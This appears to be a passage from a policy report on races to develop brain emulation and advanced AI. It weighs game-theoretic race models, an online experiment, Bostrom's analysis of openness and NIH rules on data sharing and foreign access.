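Applied to emulation, the model's figures cover only the disasters that developers themselves want to avoid. If a ruthless group of copies seized power, almost everyone would suffer, as in the model. But if a laboratory hurried and produced a person with severe brain damage, its rivals would hardly suffer, and they would get another chance to finish first. They would prefer that outcome to the laboratory's success, which means an enmity above 1, outside the range Armstrong and his co-authors consider. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a model with many rounds, in which the risk falls on the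 careless developer alone. That model also leaves out the emulation, which would be harmed most and has no say in how much care the developers take.

The 2013 model also has no regulator to inspect a team or punish it for cutting corners. For emulation, this assumption is most accurate for the last and most dangerous part of the race, which existing law hardly covers.

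## When regulation makes a race safer

*To regulate or not* adds a simple form of inspection, which the 2013 race model lacks. Developers choose between safe and unsafe work in every round, and they lose a round's income if someone discovers they skipped precautions. In some of these races, a rule that requires safe work leaves even the developers better off. In others, it has no effect or slows work that was worth the risk.

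| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| W | Rounds needed to finish by working safely | 100 (short race) or 1,000,000 (long race) |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| b | Income available in each round | 4 |
| c | Cost of precautions in each round | 1 |
| s | Speed of unsafe work, if safe work has speed 1 | 1.5 |
| p_r | Chance that a developer who is always unsafe has a setback and loses everything | varies |
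| p_fo | Chance per round that an unsafe developer is found out | varies |

Developers compete in pairs and share each round's income in proportion to their speed. Without inspection, two safe developers earn 1 each per round after paying for precautions, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If only one is safe, it earns 0.6 and its rival earns 2.4.

The 100 developers tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most, with occasional errors, rather than calculating an equilibrium. A developer can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe, which means it starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

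### A short race

A race counts as short if the prize divided by the number of rounds is far larger than the income per round. With 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so an income of 4 per round hardly matters.

Suppose constant unsafe work carries a 60% risk of losing everything. Two safe developers get 50 a round each. Two unsafe ones finish in two-thirds of the time, which would give them 75 a round each without the risk but gives them only 30 with it. Both would therefore do better if both worked safely. But an unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize, worth 60 a round after allowing for the risk, and leaves the rival almost nothing, so unsafe work spreads.

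Safe work is better for the pair if

p_r > 1 − 1/s

but it spreads only if

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

The second formula gives the risk above which a developer does better by being safe when its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. When s is 1.5, the two formulas give thresholds of 33% and 78%.

| Risk of a setback | Better for both developers | What spreads | Effect of requiring safe work |
|---|---|---|---|
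| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work | Slows work that was worth the risk |
| 33–78% | Safe work | Unsafe work | Leaves both better off |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work | Little or none |

With five developers, the middle range extends up to 94%, because it takes only one unsafe developer to beat the rest.

Inspection does little to deter unsafe work in a short race, because the income an inspector can confiscate is small compared with the prize. An unsafe developer with a safe rival earns about 160 in income before it finishes, while the prize is 10,000. To change behaviour, the regulator has to put the prize at risk. At a 60% risk of a setback, safe work would spread if unsafe developers also had at least a 45% chance of forfeiting the prize.

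The model measures social welfare by the developers' average earnings, which overstates the case for leaving low-risk races unregulated. Suppose each setback also causes outsiders nine times the developer's loss. Unsafe work then does more harm than good once the risk passes about 3%, instead of 33%. Developers would still choose it at any risk up to 78%, so a rule would be useful at risks between about 3% and 78%.

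### A long race

If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so developers care mainly about income. Speed then matters much less, and detection matters more because a developer who cheats now has income to lose.

In the model, developers in a long race can lower their own earnings by being too careful. Without inspection, conditionally safe work spreads once the risk passes 25%, but two unsafe developers would earn more than a safe pair at any risk up to 50%. At 40%, they would average 1.2 a round each, compared with 1 each for the safe pair. *To regulate or not* concludes that regulators should encourage faster, riskier work in such cases.

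That conclusion depends partly on an odd feature of the formulas. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe rival also acts unsafely from the second round on, yet the formulas assign it no risk of a setback. If it faced the same risk as its rival, the 25% threshold would rise to 50% and this excess of caution would disappear.

The warning about heavy inspection is more convincing. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat in each round, safe work spreads no matter how low the risk is. At a risk of 10%, two developers who would each have earned 1.8 a round by being unsafe now earn 1 each, which is a real loss if nobody else is in danger.

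### Developers with unequal influence

In the models so far, every developer was equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed developers in networks where each competes with its neighbours and copies the successful ones. A grid in which everyone has four or eight neighbours gave nearly the same results as before, but networks with a few highly connected hubs made a large difference. In short races on these networks, safe work survived at lower levels of risk, so the range of risk levels that needed regulation shrank but didn't disappear. In long races, there was hardly any need to encourage risk-taking.

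The improvement seems to come from the hubs' higher earnings. A hub takes part in more races, so it earns more and its neighbours copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, the benefit mostly disappeared.

They also tried making the best-connected developers, or hubs, permanently safe. In short races, a few safe hubs could shift most of the population towards safety where that was desirable, and they did relatively little damage where it wasn't. In long races, making only the largest hub permanently safe, one developer in a thousand, was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where riskier work would have brought greater benefits. Regulating only the leading firms could therefore be cheap and effective, but the effects of misjudging the kind of race would spread just as easily.

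### How people played

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a version of this game online. Of the 471 participants they recruited, 340 finished. Each pair played rival companies, with the earlier model's round payoffs of 1, 2, 0.6 and 2.4. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, for an expected length of nine rounds.

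The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. If the two companies tied, they split the prize. A winner could then lose all its earnings from the race, with a probability equal to the share of its choices that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Losers always kept their round payoffs.

| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round |
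|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference (the effect size, Cohen's d, was −0.03). They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, and it didn't.

People took more risks at 10% than at 60% or 90%, but the effect sizes were fairly small (0.34 and 0.32). The comparison is weak because the team added the 10% group later, and about 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two groups. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite.

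In exploratory analyses, the odds that a participant would make an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one. For somebody who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option, that means a 70% chance of an unsafe choice. Some of this increase may reflect differences between pairs. In a model that gave each pair its own baseline, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

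The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker still. Being a step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only after a round in which both players had been safe. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the relationship slightly reversed. The result was also no longer statistically significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices. The experiment therefore gives more reason to worry that competitors will copy a reckless rival than that they will take risks because they are behind.

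### When expectations are enough

The same game shows what a regulator would have to change. Suppose each player must play safe in every round or unsafe in every round, and the race lasts the expected nine rounds. Two safe players each get half the prize plus nine points, for a total of 59. A safe player against an unsafe rival gets only 5.4. An unsafe player gets 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against an unsafe one, before allowing for the risk of losing everything.

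| Maximum risk | Unsafe play against a safe rival (safe play earns 59) | Unsafe play against an unsafe rival (safe play earns 5.4) | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 | Both unsafe |
| 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 | Both safe, or both unsafe |
| 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 | Both safe, or both unsafe |
| 95% | 6.1 | 3.4 | Both safe |

When the maximum risk is below about 51.5% (1 − 59/121.6), unsafe play is the best reply to any rival, so only unsafe play is stable. Above about 92.1% (1 − 5.4/68), safe play is always the best reply, so only safe play is stable. Between these values, the best reply is to match the rival, so both outcomes are stable. Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones once the risk passes 13%. From 13% to 51.5%, both players would therefore benefit from a rule requiring safe play, but it would need enforcement because each could still gain by breaking it.

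In the middle range, a player who expects its rival to act safely has no reason to cheat. A regulator therefore only has to convince each side that the other will act safely; it doesn't have to make cheating unprofitable. At a maximum risk of 60%, a player should act safely if it thinks there is at least a 68% chance that its rival will. At a maximum risk of 90%, a 3% chance is enough. Public commitments that start on the same day could give each side this confidence, as could inspectors who publish what they find but can't punish anyone.

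This is less reassuring if players can change their behaviour during the race. A player who makes one unsafe choice and then stays safe beats an always-safe rival by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% chance of losing everything. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore find that always being safe is never an equilibrium once players can respond to each other. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium strategy is to be conditionally safe. At 60%, both players are unsafe throughout. A regulator would have to detect a single lapse or stop a half-step lead from winning the whole prize.

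Real people didn't follow the theory closely either. Two conditionally safe players would never make an unsafe choice, yet more than half of the choices at 90% were unsafe. The stakes were small, and many participants may not have worked out the odds, but a regulator would still take a risk by assuming that developers will settle on the safe outcome just because it is stable.

Language models are not yet reliable substitutes for human players. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested seven models in races with two to five players. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the race or miscalculate their expected payoffs. The models' strategies differed greatly, and presenting the game differently could change their choices even when the rules stayed the same.

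### Two firms that can pause

Fudenberg and Koh's two firms, which risk a shared disaster once the leader's technology gets ahead of safety research, can choose any speed from 0, a pause, to 1, racing. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between the two. A disaster would end both firms' profits permanently. Until one happens, each firm's profit is

e^(αA − βA′)

where A is its own capability and A′ is its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's.

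The firms can settle into a pattern that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. If they are level, they race until they reach the limit of what is safe and then advance at speed g. If they are slightly past the limit, they pause until safety research catches up. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader may slow down to let it. But firms that are far past the limit keep racing, because the pause they would need is too long to be worthwhile.

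Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard, a single rate of disaster that summarises the danger of racing from the safe limit.

| Effective hazard | What can last | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5–1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff equals the extra growth in profits when both firms race. If racing made profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster, the firms would agree to pace only if racing carried at least about an 18% chance of disaster each year. That is an alarming risk to accept, and it follows from the assumption that firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

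The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone also loses ground to its rival. In one example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader expects its rival to race whatever happens. Racing is worth 0.3448 to the leader, while slowing until its rival catches up and then resuming the race is worth 0.3396. The leader therefore races, although both firms would prefer to pace together. Racing is worth only about 1.5% more to the leader, so a small reward for slowing down could change its decision.

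Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but it also makes racing less dangerous, because technology takes longer to get far past the safe limit. Suppose the hazard is zero at the limit and rises steadily beyond it, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. By the paper's formulas, when the speed of safety research, g, is 0.5, racing can last if the hazard rises by no more than about 7.5 per unit of distance. That maximum falls to about 4.8 when g is 0.9, but never below 4, however close safety research comes to the firms' top speed. If the hazard instead jumped to a fixed level once technology passed the limit, fast enough safety research would end the racing equilibrium.

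Between the two cutoffs, the prospect that the rival will start racing too deters cheating, so pacing lasts only if inspectors detect cheating soon enough. With the numbers in the table and a constant hazard, the longest workable delay is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating fastest when the hazard is only moderate.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for pacing, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. These statements could change what firms expect of each other, which matters most when racing and pacing are both possible outcomes. But if firms think the danger is below the lower cutoff, promises to pace development won't hold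 without enforcement, even if outside evaluators track unreleased models.

### Rules for an emulation race

It is unclear whether a race to emulate a human brain would be short or long in the sense of the 2019 model. The work may take decades, but the model's distinction depends on how the prize compares with the income along the way. At $30 million a year, the whole field would receive $900 million over 30 years. If the first human emulation were worth tens of billions of dollars, the race would count as short, and losing a grant would deter hardly anyone. If partial emulations became profitable, perhaps for testing drugs, laboratories would have more to lose and inspections would work better.

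The advantage of skipping precautions is also unknown. It might be small, since scanning a brain takes far longer than testing a model of it. But even if unsafe work were only 10% faster, the range in which two developers need a rule would run from 9% to 70%, because a developer with a slight lead still wins the whole prize. Nobody has measured g for emulation either, and people would first have to agree on what it covers, which might include tests for suffering, better computer security and new laws.

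A developer's risk from a setback depends partly on who suffers the harm. A laboratory that produced a brain-damaged emulation might lose little, so under the 2019 model it would fall in the range where regulation only slows development. If a regulator made the laboratory pay for the emulation's lifetime care, the laboratory would bear some of the loss, which could make it more careful even without inspections.

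| Measure | Short race | Always safe or always unsafe | Pacing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Works if cheats lose the right to use what they build | Works if each side trusts that the other will comply | Can limit speed to g |
| Inspection | Does little unless cheats lose the prize | Shows each side that the other is safe | Leaves less time to build a secret lead |
| Fine | Must be comparable to the prize | Must exceed about 56 points at 10% risk, or 22 at 60%, to rule out unsafe play | Must take a larger share from a firm that gets ahead |

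A licence looks the most useful of the three for emulation, because a regulator could refuse to let a laboratory run a human emulation unless it had followed the rules at every earlier stage. A laboratory that broke the rules could therefore lose the prize, which can't happen under ordinary inspection. Licensing only two teams instead of five would also lower the upper end of the range in which unsafe work spreads despite being worse for everyone, from 94% to 78%. However, the licensed teams would have more power, and a team without a licence could move abroad. States competing over copied labour would have no regulator above them, so they would have to rely on the threat of resuming the race.

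Fines are harder to set high enough. If inspectors catch only half the cheats, the fine needed at a maximum risk of 10% doubles from 56 points to 112, which is more than the prize and more than many laboratories could pay. In the pacing game, a flat tax on profits would have no effect because it takes the same share from fast and slow firms. A levy that rose with capability could work. If it reduced both α and β by a fifth, the upper cutoff in the example would fall from 1 to 0.8, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a constant hazard of 0.9.

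Inspections would be most useful early, while laboratories still need large scanning facilities and animal experiments. They would also need to cover the final months, when a laboratory might win by skipping a single test. A regulator who waited until emulation technology had advanced well beyond what anyone knew how to make safe would find it much harder to negotiate a pause, because at that point the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's game prefer to keep racing.

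## Bostrom's analysis of openness in AI research

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that sharing too much could help rivals catch up, leaving a leading developer without enough time to make advanced AI safe. He still favoured nearly all openness in the near term.

Bostrom usually uses "openness" to mean releasing code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He treats other things a developer might share as separate cases because they have different effects.

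| What a developer shares | Bostrom's long-term view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Risky near the end of a race, less so early on | Rivals catch up |
| Data | Much the same as science and code | Rivals catch up, and users may lose privacy |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, unless they reveal too much else | Outsiders can help |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Governments can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
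| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Rivals have less reason to fear losing |

The near-term case for openness is that code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so releasing them lets more people benefit. Bostrom expected faster AI progress to do more good than harm for some time, for example by reducing the 1.2 million road deaths a year.

In the long run, openness may reduce research funding, because a company earns less from an idea it can't keep to itself. A rule that made everyone publish could therefore speed up or slow down progress. If one laboratory chooses to publish, progress probably speeds up, especially when the work is theoretical or improves methods. Emulation research is mostly work of this kind, and it depends more on grants and donations than on selling products.

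### How sharing uses up a lead

Bostrom's long-term worry is the control problem, which is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend. Part of the solution may have to wait until the rest of the system works. He gives the example of a developer that then needs six more months to design, build and test the controls.

Suppose this developer is two years ahead of its nearest rival, but sharing its methods cuts the lead to three months. In the table, month 0 is the day the leader's system first works.

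| | Methods kept private | Methods shared |
|---|---|---|
| Leader finishes its safety work | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Rival's system first works | Month 24 | Month 3 |
| If the rival skips safety work | Leader is first by 18 months | Rival is first by 3 months |
| If the rival also takes six months | Leader is first by 24 months | Leader is first by 3 months |

Sharing is dangerous here only if the rival is willing to skip the safety work, but sharing can also increase the number of rivals able to build the AI. If each has a 10% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless rises from 10% with one rival to 65% with ten. Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open* (2015) makes the same point with a careful Dr Good, who publishes her discoveries but delays building the AI, and a Dr Amoral, who downloads them and switches the AI on.

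A lead also lets a developer accept a less effective system. But Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, hardware improvements would take about 13 years to make up the difference, so even a two-year lead would be far too short. The leader would need much more hardware than its rivals, or an agreement that stopped them from running the unsafe version.

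Openness has the opposite effect if, as Gan assumes, laboratories publish every capability finding immediately. Each of N laboratories then has a 1/N chance of winning, no matter how much it contributes. In his example, three laboratories would put 0.06% of their effort into research, the same as under a joint agreement. If he removes only the contest between them, they would put in 0.33%.

But Gan accepts that private research would give laboratories a reason to speed up again. A field where developers share most methods but keep the final improvements secret would therefore have the problem Bostrom describes and little of the protection Gan hopes for.

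### What Bostrom weighs against the danger

Openness may bring the benefits of AI sooner. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so a short delay matters a great deal to people alive today if advanced AI could greatly extend their lives. It matters much less to someone who gives future generations equal weight and mainly wants to avoid extinction. Bostrom thinks openness would have only a modest effect on speed, so neither consideration settles whether he favors it.

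Bostrom has since written more about the interests of people alive today, arguing in 2026 that they would often do best if developers reached human-level AI quickly and then paused briefly before fully deploying it. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls such support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. The pause would be possible only if somebody had a large enough lead, so Bostrom's earlier warning about openness still applies.

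Outside scrutiny is a stronger argument for sharing. Developers soon find out when a system doesn't work, but they can fool themselves about its safety for much longer. Outsiders may therefore improve safety more than performance. They may also care more about safety, since everyone benefits from it. An unusually careful group might lose focus if it admits less careful people, but Bostrom notes that most groups will believe they are unusually careful.

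This benefit could offset part of the lost lead. If outsiders helped the developer in the example finish its safety work in two months instead of six, a three-month lead would be enough. But it would leave only one month to spare, compared with 18 if the developer had kept its methods private and worked alone.

Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will control advanced AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom agrees that it is an advantage, but he worries that many AI powers would find it harder to agree with one another. If dangerous microbes became cheap to make and expensive to defend against, one reckless power could cause a disaster. He also cites Hanson's forecast of copied workers, since a country that protected digital minds could lose the work those minds do to countries that didn't. By spreading power, openness could therefore make it harder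 to agree on a limit on copying.

Who gains power also depends on what is scarce. If everyone has the algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever owns the most computers, usually governments and large companies. But if computers are plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group might find it. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Each researcher has a given key idea at rate r a year, and building the AI takes k such ideas. Over y years, the chances of success are

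one researcher: (1 − e^(−ry))^k

n researchers working together: (1 − e^(−rny))^k

Suppose r is 0.01 and the work lasts ten years.

| Ideas still missing | One researcher succeeds | A team of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.09% | 25% |
| One | 9.5% | 63% |

The team is about 290 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher when three ideas are missing, but less than seven times as likely when only one is, so publishing the first two ideas removes most of the team's advantage. In emulation, this would matter most if neuroscience were the last obstacle, because a hardware overhang would let a small group run many copies of an emulation as soon as it found the missing idea.

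### The case for developing AI in the open

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, prefer open development, though they call this an intuition. They were working on OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's. They distrust any elite group that claims to know what is best for everyone. Somebody could subvert the group's leaders or take it over by force, or a member could defect with its secrets. In an open project, outsiders can find flaws in the theory and the code.

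Goertzel and Pitt accept that terrorists could copy an open project and turn it into something dangerous. But a lot of dangerous knowledge is already public, and terrorist groups make little use of it, apparently because few of their members can turn research into working technology. Goertzel and Pitt admit that nobody knows how much protection this lack of skill gives. It probably gives less now that AI can write much of the code.

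Like Eckersley and Sandberg, they argue for starting early, while progress is gradual enough for ethical work to keep up. They think governments are unlikely to ban AGI because it is too useful and nobody can draw a clear line between it and ordinary software. A ban that some countries ignored might be worse than none, since it could leave the work to people who care less about ethics.

Recent defenders of openness put more weight on the dangers of closed AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks proprietary systems that control what everyone reads are a greater short-term danger than misuse of open ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists outside oversight, easier research, wider use and less concentrated power as benefits of open-weight models. It adds that these benefits depend on how much else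 the developer shares, such as training data and documentation.

According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), recent research attributes many harms more to the wide availability of capable AI, including through proprietary services, than to openness. That is a fair objection to blaming open models for every misuse, but a company can still repair or withdraw a service it runs itself. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a warning that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer may be unable to fix flaws in copies already released.

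The argument about power seems the strongest of these, because it still holds if a closed developer is competent and careful. But it doesn't solve Bostrom's problem. The careless rival in his account could be an ordinary company three months behind, rather than a terrorist.

### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing research helps people misuse it more than it helps others prevent misuse. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. Critics of the delay borrowed an argument from computer security, where researchers often publish software flaws so that people can fix them. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and released it to show that withholding it was futile.

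Whether the comparison works depends on what defenders can do with the information.

| Published knowledge | Available defence | How it reaches people |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | A patch, often within weeks | Usually by automatic update |
| A way to copy a building's master key | Replacing the master-key system | One building at a time |
| How to make a virus that resists vaccines | Perhaps none | – |
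| How to enrich uranium | Nothing adequate against the bomb | – |

Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are harder to fix than software flaws because they exploit normal social behaviour. For example, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. No update can stop people from recognising each other by voice, and screening every call would be expensive and intrusive. Detection tools can also help attackers. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, used a detector to filter its output, and the articles that got through were harder to detect.

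They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their analysis excludes the general benefits of science, so it doesn't follow that researchers should keep all of those results secret. It also excludes the effects of competition, which are Bostrom's main concern.

The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use its findings but not to discover them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". A new insight mostly helps experts, while code helps people with less skill and trained parameters help those who can't afford to train a model. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should instead ask what policy they would want their whole field to follow.

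### What has changed since 2017

Bostrom wrote that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their work, and that OpenAI had made openness part of its brand. In *Clopen AI*, a response to an earlier version of his paper, Krakovna (2016) noted that people who worked on AI safety already disagreed about openness. OpenAI has since shifted to releasing mainly proprietary models, though it has also released some open-weight ones. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, other open-weight models come from Mistral in France and from Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.

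This changes how sharing affects a race. Bostrom mostly considered leaders sharing methods that help others catch up. If a company five months behind releases its model instead, the leader keeps its five-month lead, but many more developers may be five months behind. The risk then comes more from the larger number of rivals, any of which might be careless, than from a shorter lead.

Bostrom also expected differences in computing power and data to remain after everyone had the same algorithms. An open-weight release also passes on much of the value of the developer's computing and data. Recipients still need hardware to run or improve the model, but they don't have to pay for the original training. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task (cited in *Beyond the Binary*, 2026). A six-month safety programme would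 fit within most of that range but not all of it.

Bostrom also assumed that safety research would be fairly open anyway, so a general increase in openness would mostly speed up other work. *On closed-door AI safety research* challenges this. It attributes most unpublished safety work to lack of time or to results too minor to publish, but argues that companies may also withhold important findings for reasons such as marketing or worries about regulation. Rivals might then build more powerful systems without the best available safety methods. If companies do this often, a rule requiring them to share safety findings would be more useful than Bostrom's analysis suggests.

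However, sharing those findings might not make the final systems safer. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes a hypothetical breakthrough, known to every company and government, that reduces the resources needed to align many AI systems. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* adds that companies might still deploy equally risky systems several years later, probably because they would use the saved resources to make their systems more powerful instead of safer. In the 2013 race model, by contrast, reducing the resources needed for precautions lowered the risk. Bostrom's claim that openness about safety seems "unambiguously good" therefore depends on how developers respond, and a required safety standard would make a good response more likely.

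### Brain scans combine safety and capability

An AI laboratory can publish a safety test without publishing the model it tested. That is harder with an emulation of a person, because the same scan contains the person's useful skills and the values that might make the copy trustworthy. An outsider checking whether the copy kept those values would need to question it and compare it with records of the donor. But anyone given the scan and the software for that purpose could also put the copy to work.

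Shevlane and Dafoe use "sufficiency" to mean how much a publication provides of what someone would need to cause harm. A connectome on its own would have low sufficiency today, because nobody can turn it into a working person. Once good emulation software was public, a detailed enough scan would provide nearly everything except the hardware. The Goldilocks zone would then include anyone who could afford to run an emulation but not to scan a brain, and it would grow as computers got cheaper. Nor could anyone send out a patch, since the victim would be the copy itself.

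They also consider "transferability", or how easily knowledge meant for defence can help an attacker. Tests of an emulation's fidelity could be highly transferable. If a test shows that a copy forms memories incorrectly, a careful laboratory learns not to run the copy for long, but a careless one can use the same result to decide what to fix next. Publishing the test might make both laboratories' emulations safer, but it might also help the careless one finish sooner.

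Bostrom says little about data, and what he says applies poorly to brain scans. He notes that many datasets matter only for a particular application and that researchers could often use others just as well. That may be true of images used to train tracing software. But no other dataset can replace a scan of a particular person, and releasing one would sacrifice far more privacy than releasing most AI datasets.

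Developers could still publish some of the safety work without releasing a human scan. They could share virtual painkillers and tests for brain damage developed on flies and mice, and report how often human emulations passed those tests. They could also disclose whom they had scanned, who controlled the copies and how many were running. But tests that work on mice might miss damage to a human personality, so outside researchers would also need to send tests to wherever the laboratory kept the scan.

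Emulations might need less safety work than other AI. Goertzel and Pitt expected that people could understand an accurate digital human with a very human-like body by analogy with ordinary humans. If so, a short lead would be less dangerous. But they warned that people often abuse great power when they have no oversight, and that greater intelligence could change a human-like mind in unpredictable ways. An emulation that could copy itself or think much faster than other people would need controls that ordinary humans don't.

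Bostrom thinks early openness does little harm if advanced AI is still far off, because the information would probably spread anyway before the final stage. Developers could publish now and become secretive later, although nobody could then rely on them to share the final result. Human emulation is perhaps decades away, which favours publishing most methods today. But if the 2026 case against emulation research is right, a finding about how the cortex learns could also help AI developers, who may be much closer to their own final stage. Publishing it may therefore not count as early openness for AI.

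## Laws and funding rules that require or restrict open research

Researchers who use public money can't always choose how open to be. The US National Institutes of Health, a major funder of brain research, requires researchers it funds to make their papers free to read and to plan how they will share their data. Since 2025 it has also barred institutions in six countries from accessing some of its data about people. The rules for AI mostly let developers decide whether to publish.

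### Papers and data that researchers must release

Before July 2025, an NIH-funded paper could stay behind a journal's paywall for up to a year. *The National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* (NIH, 2024) ended that delay. When a journal accepts a paper, researchers must now send the peer-reviewed manuscript to PubMed Central, a free public archive, which releases it once the journal publishes the article. NIH had planned to start the policy on 31 December 2025 but moved the date up to 1 July (NIH, 2025).

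The policy applies if NIH paid for any part of the work, even if the grant is old and most of the money came from elsewhere. It covers supplementary material, which often contains the detailed methods another laboratory would need. But it doesn't require anyone to write a paper, so a laboratory that keeps a finding out of journals has nothing to submit. The policy also makes manuscripts free to read without making them free to reuse. Some people who commented on the draft policy wanted the public to have full rights to reuse the text with credit, much as Janelia's licence allows for the male fly. NIH takes only the right to use the manuscript for federal purposes, which include putting it in the archive.

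The rules on data go further, because they also cover unpublished work. Since January 2023, NIH has required applicants to submit a plan for sharing their data and to follow it once NIH approves it. Data means factual records good enough for others to check and repeat a finding. Researchers should share them by the time of the related publication or the end of the funded period, whichever comes first. Laboratory notebooks, preliminary analyses and physical specimens don't count, so a laboratory could keep its slices of brain to itself but would, by default, be expected to share its images of them.

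A connectome fits that definition well. An emulation's fitted parameters may not, since modellers produce them rather than record them, and the definition doesn't mention software or trained models. NIH's policy therefore applies most clearly to the scan, which Eckersley and Sandberg's proposal would let its holder keep private, and least clearly to the software, which they wanted everyone to have.

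NIH lets researchers withhold data for legal, ethical or technical reasons if they explain them in the plan. Its discussion of these limits is mostly about consent and privacy. A researcher who feared that data on how the cortex learns would help AI developers could cite the ethical exception, but would have to persuade NIH staff that it applies.

The BRAIN Initiative, a federal programme that funds new ways to map and record brains, has its own list of data archives. Under NIH's *BRAIN Data Repository Requirements*, electron microscope images go to BossDB, light microscope images to the Brain Image Library and recordings from cells to DANDI. Researchers pay nothing to deposit data and can include the cost of preparing it in their grants. The programme's 2019 sharing policy remains in effect, according to the BRAIN Initiative's *Data Science and Informatics*. *The BRAIN Initiative data-sharing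 ecosystem* explains that the policy directs researchers to remove identifying details before they submit data. Names are easy to remove, but a wiring diagram of a brain has to include the wiring, even if it could identify the person.

NIH can delay the next year's money if a grant holder ignores the rule on papers, and can end a grant if the holder ignores the data plan. But since 1 October 2026, under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026), researchers can change an approved plan without asking first. They disclose the change in their next progress report, which may come months later.

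All these duties apply only to research funded by NIH. Private donors fund the Stanford Digital Brain Project, and investors fund Eon and Flourish. If these projects use no NIH money, the policies do not require them to release anything. The mandates therefore apply mainly to university laboratories, which publish anyway, and do not apply to the companies with the most reason to keep secrets.

### Limits on access from abroad

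On 4 April 2025, NIH closed its controlled-access archives to institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). According to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*, the archives include data on Alzheimer's disease and adolescent brain development, and NIH also ended projects already using them. NIH has separately restricted the use of controlled-access data for generative AI models (University of Pittsburgh, *Enhancing Security Measures for NIH Controlled-Access Data*).

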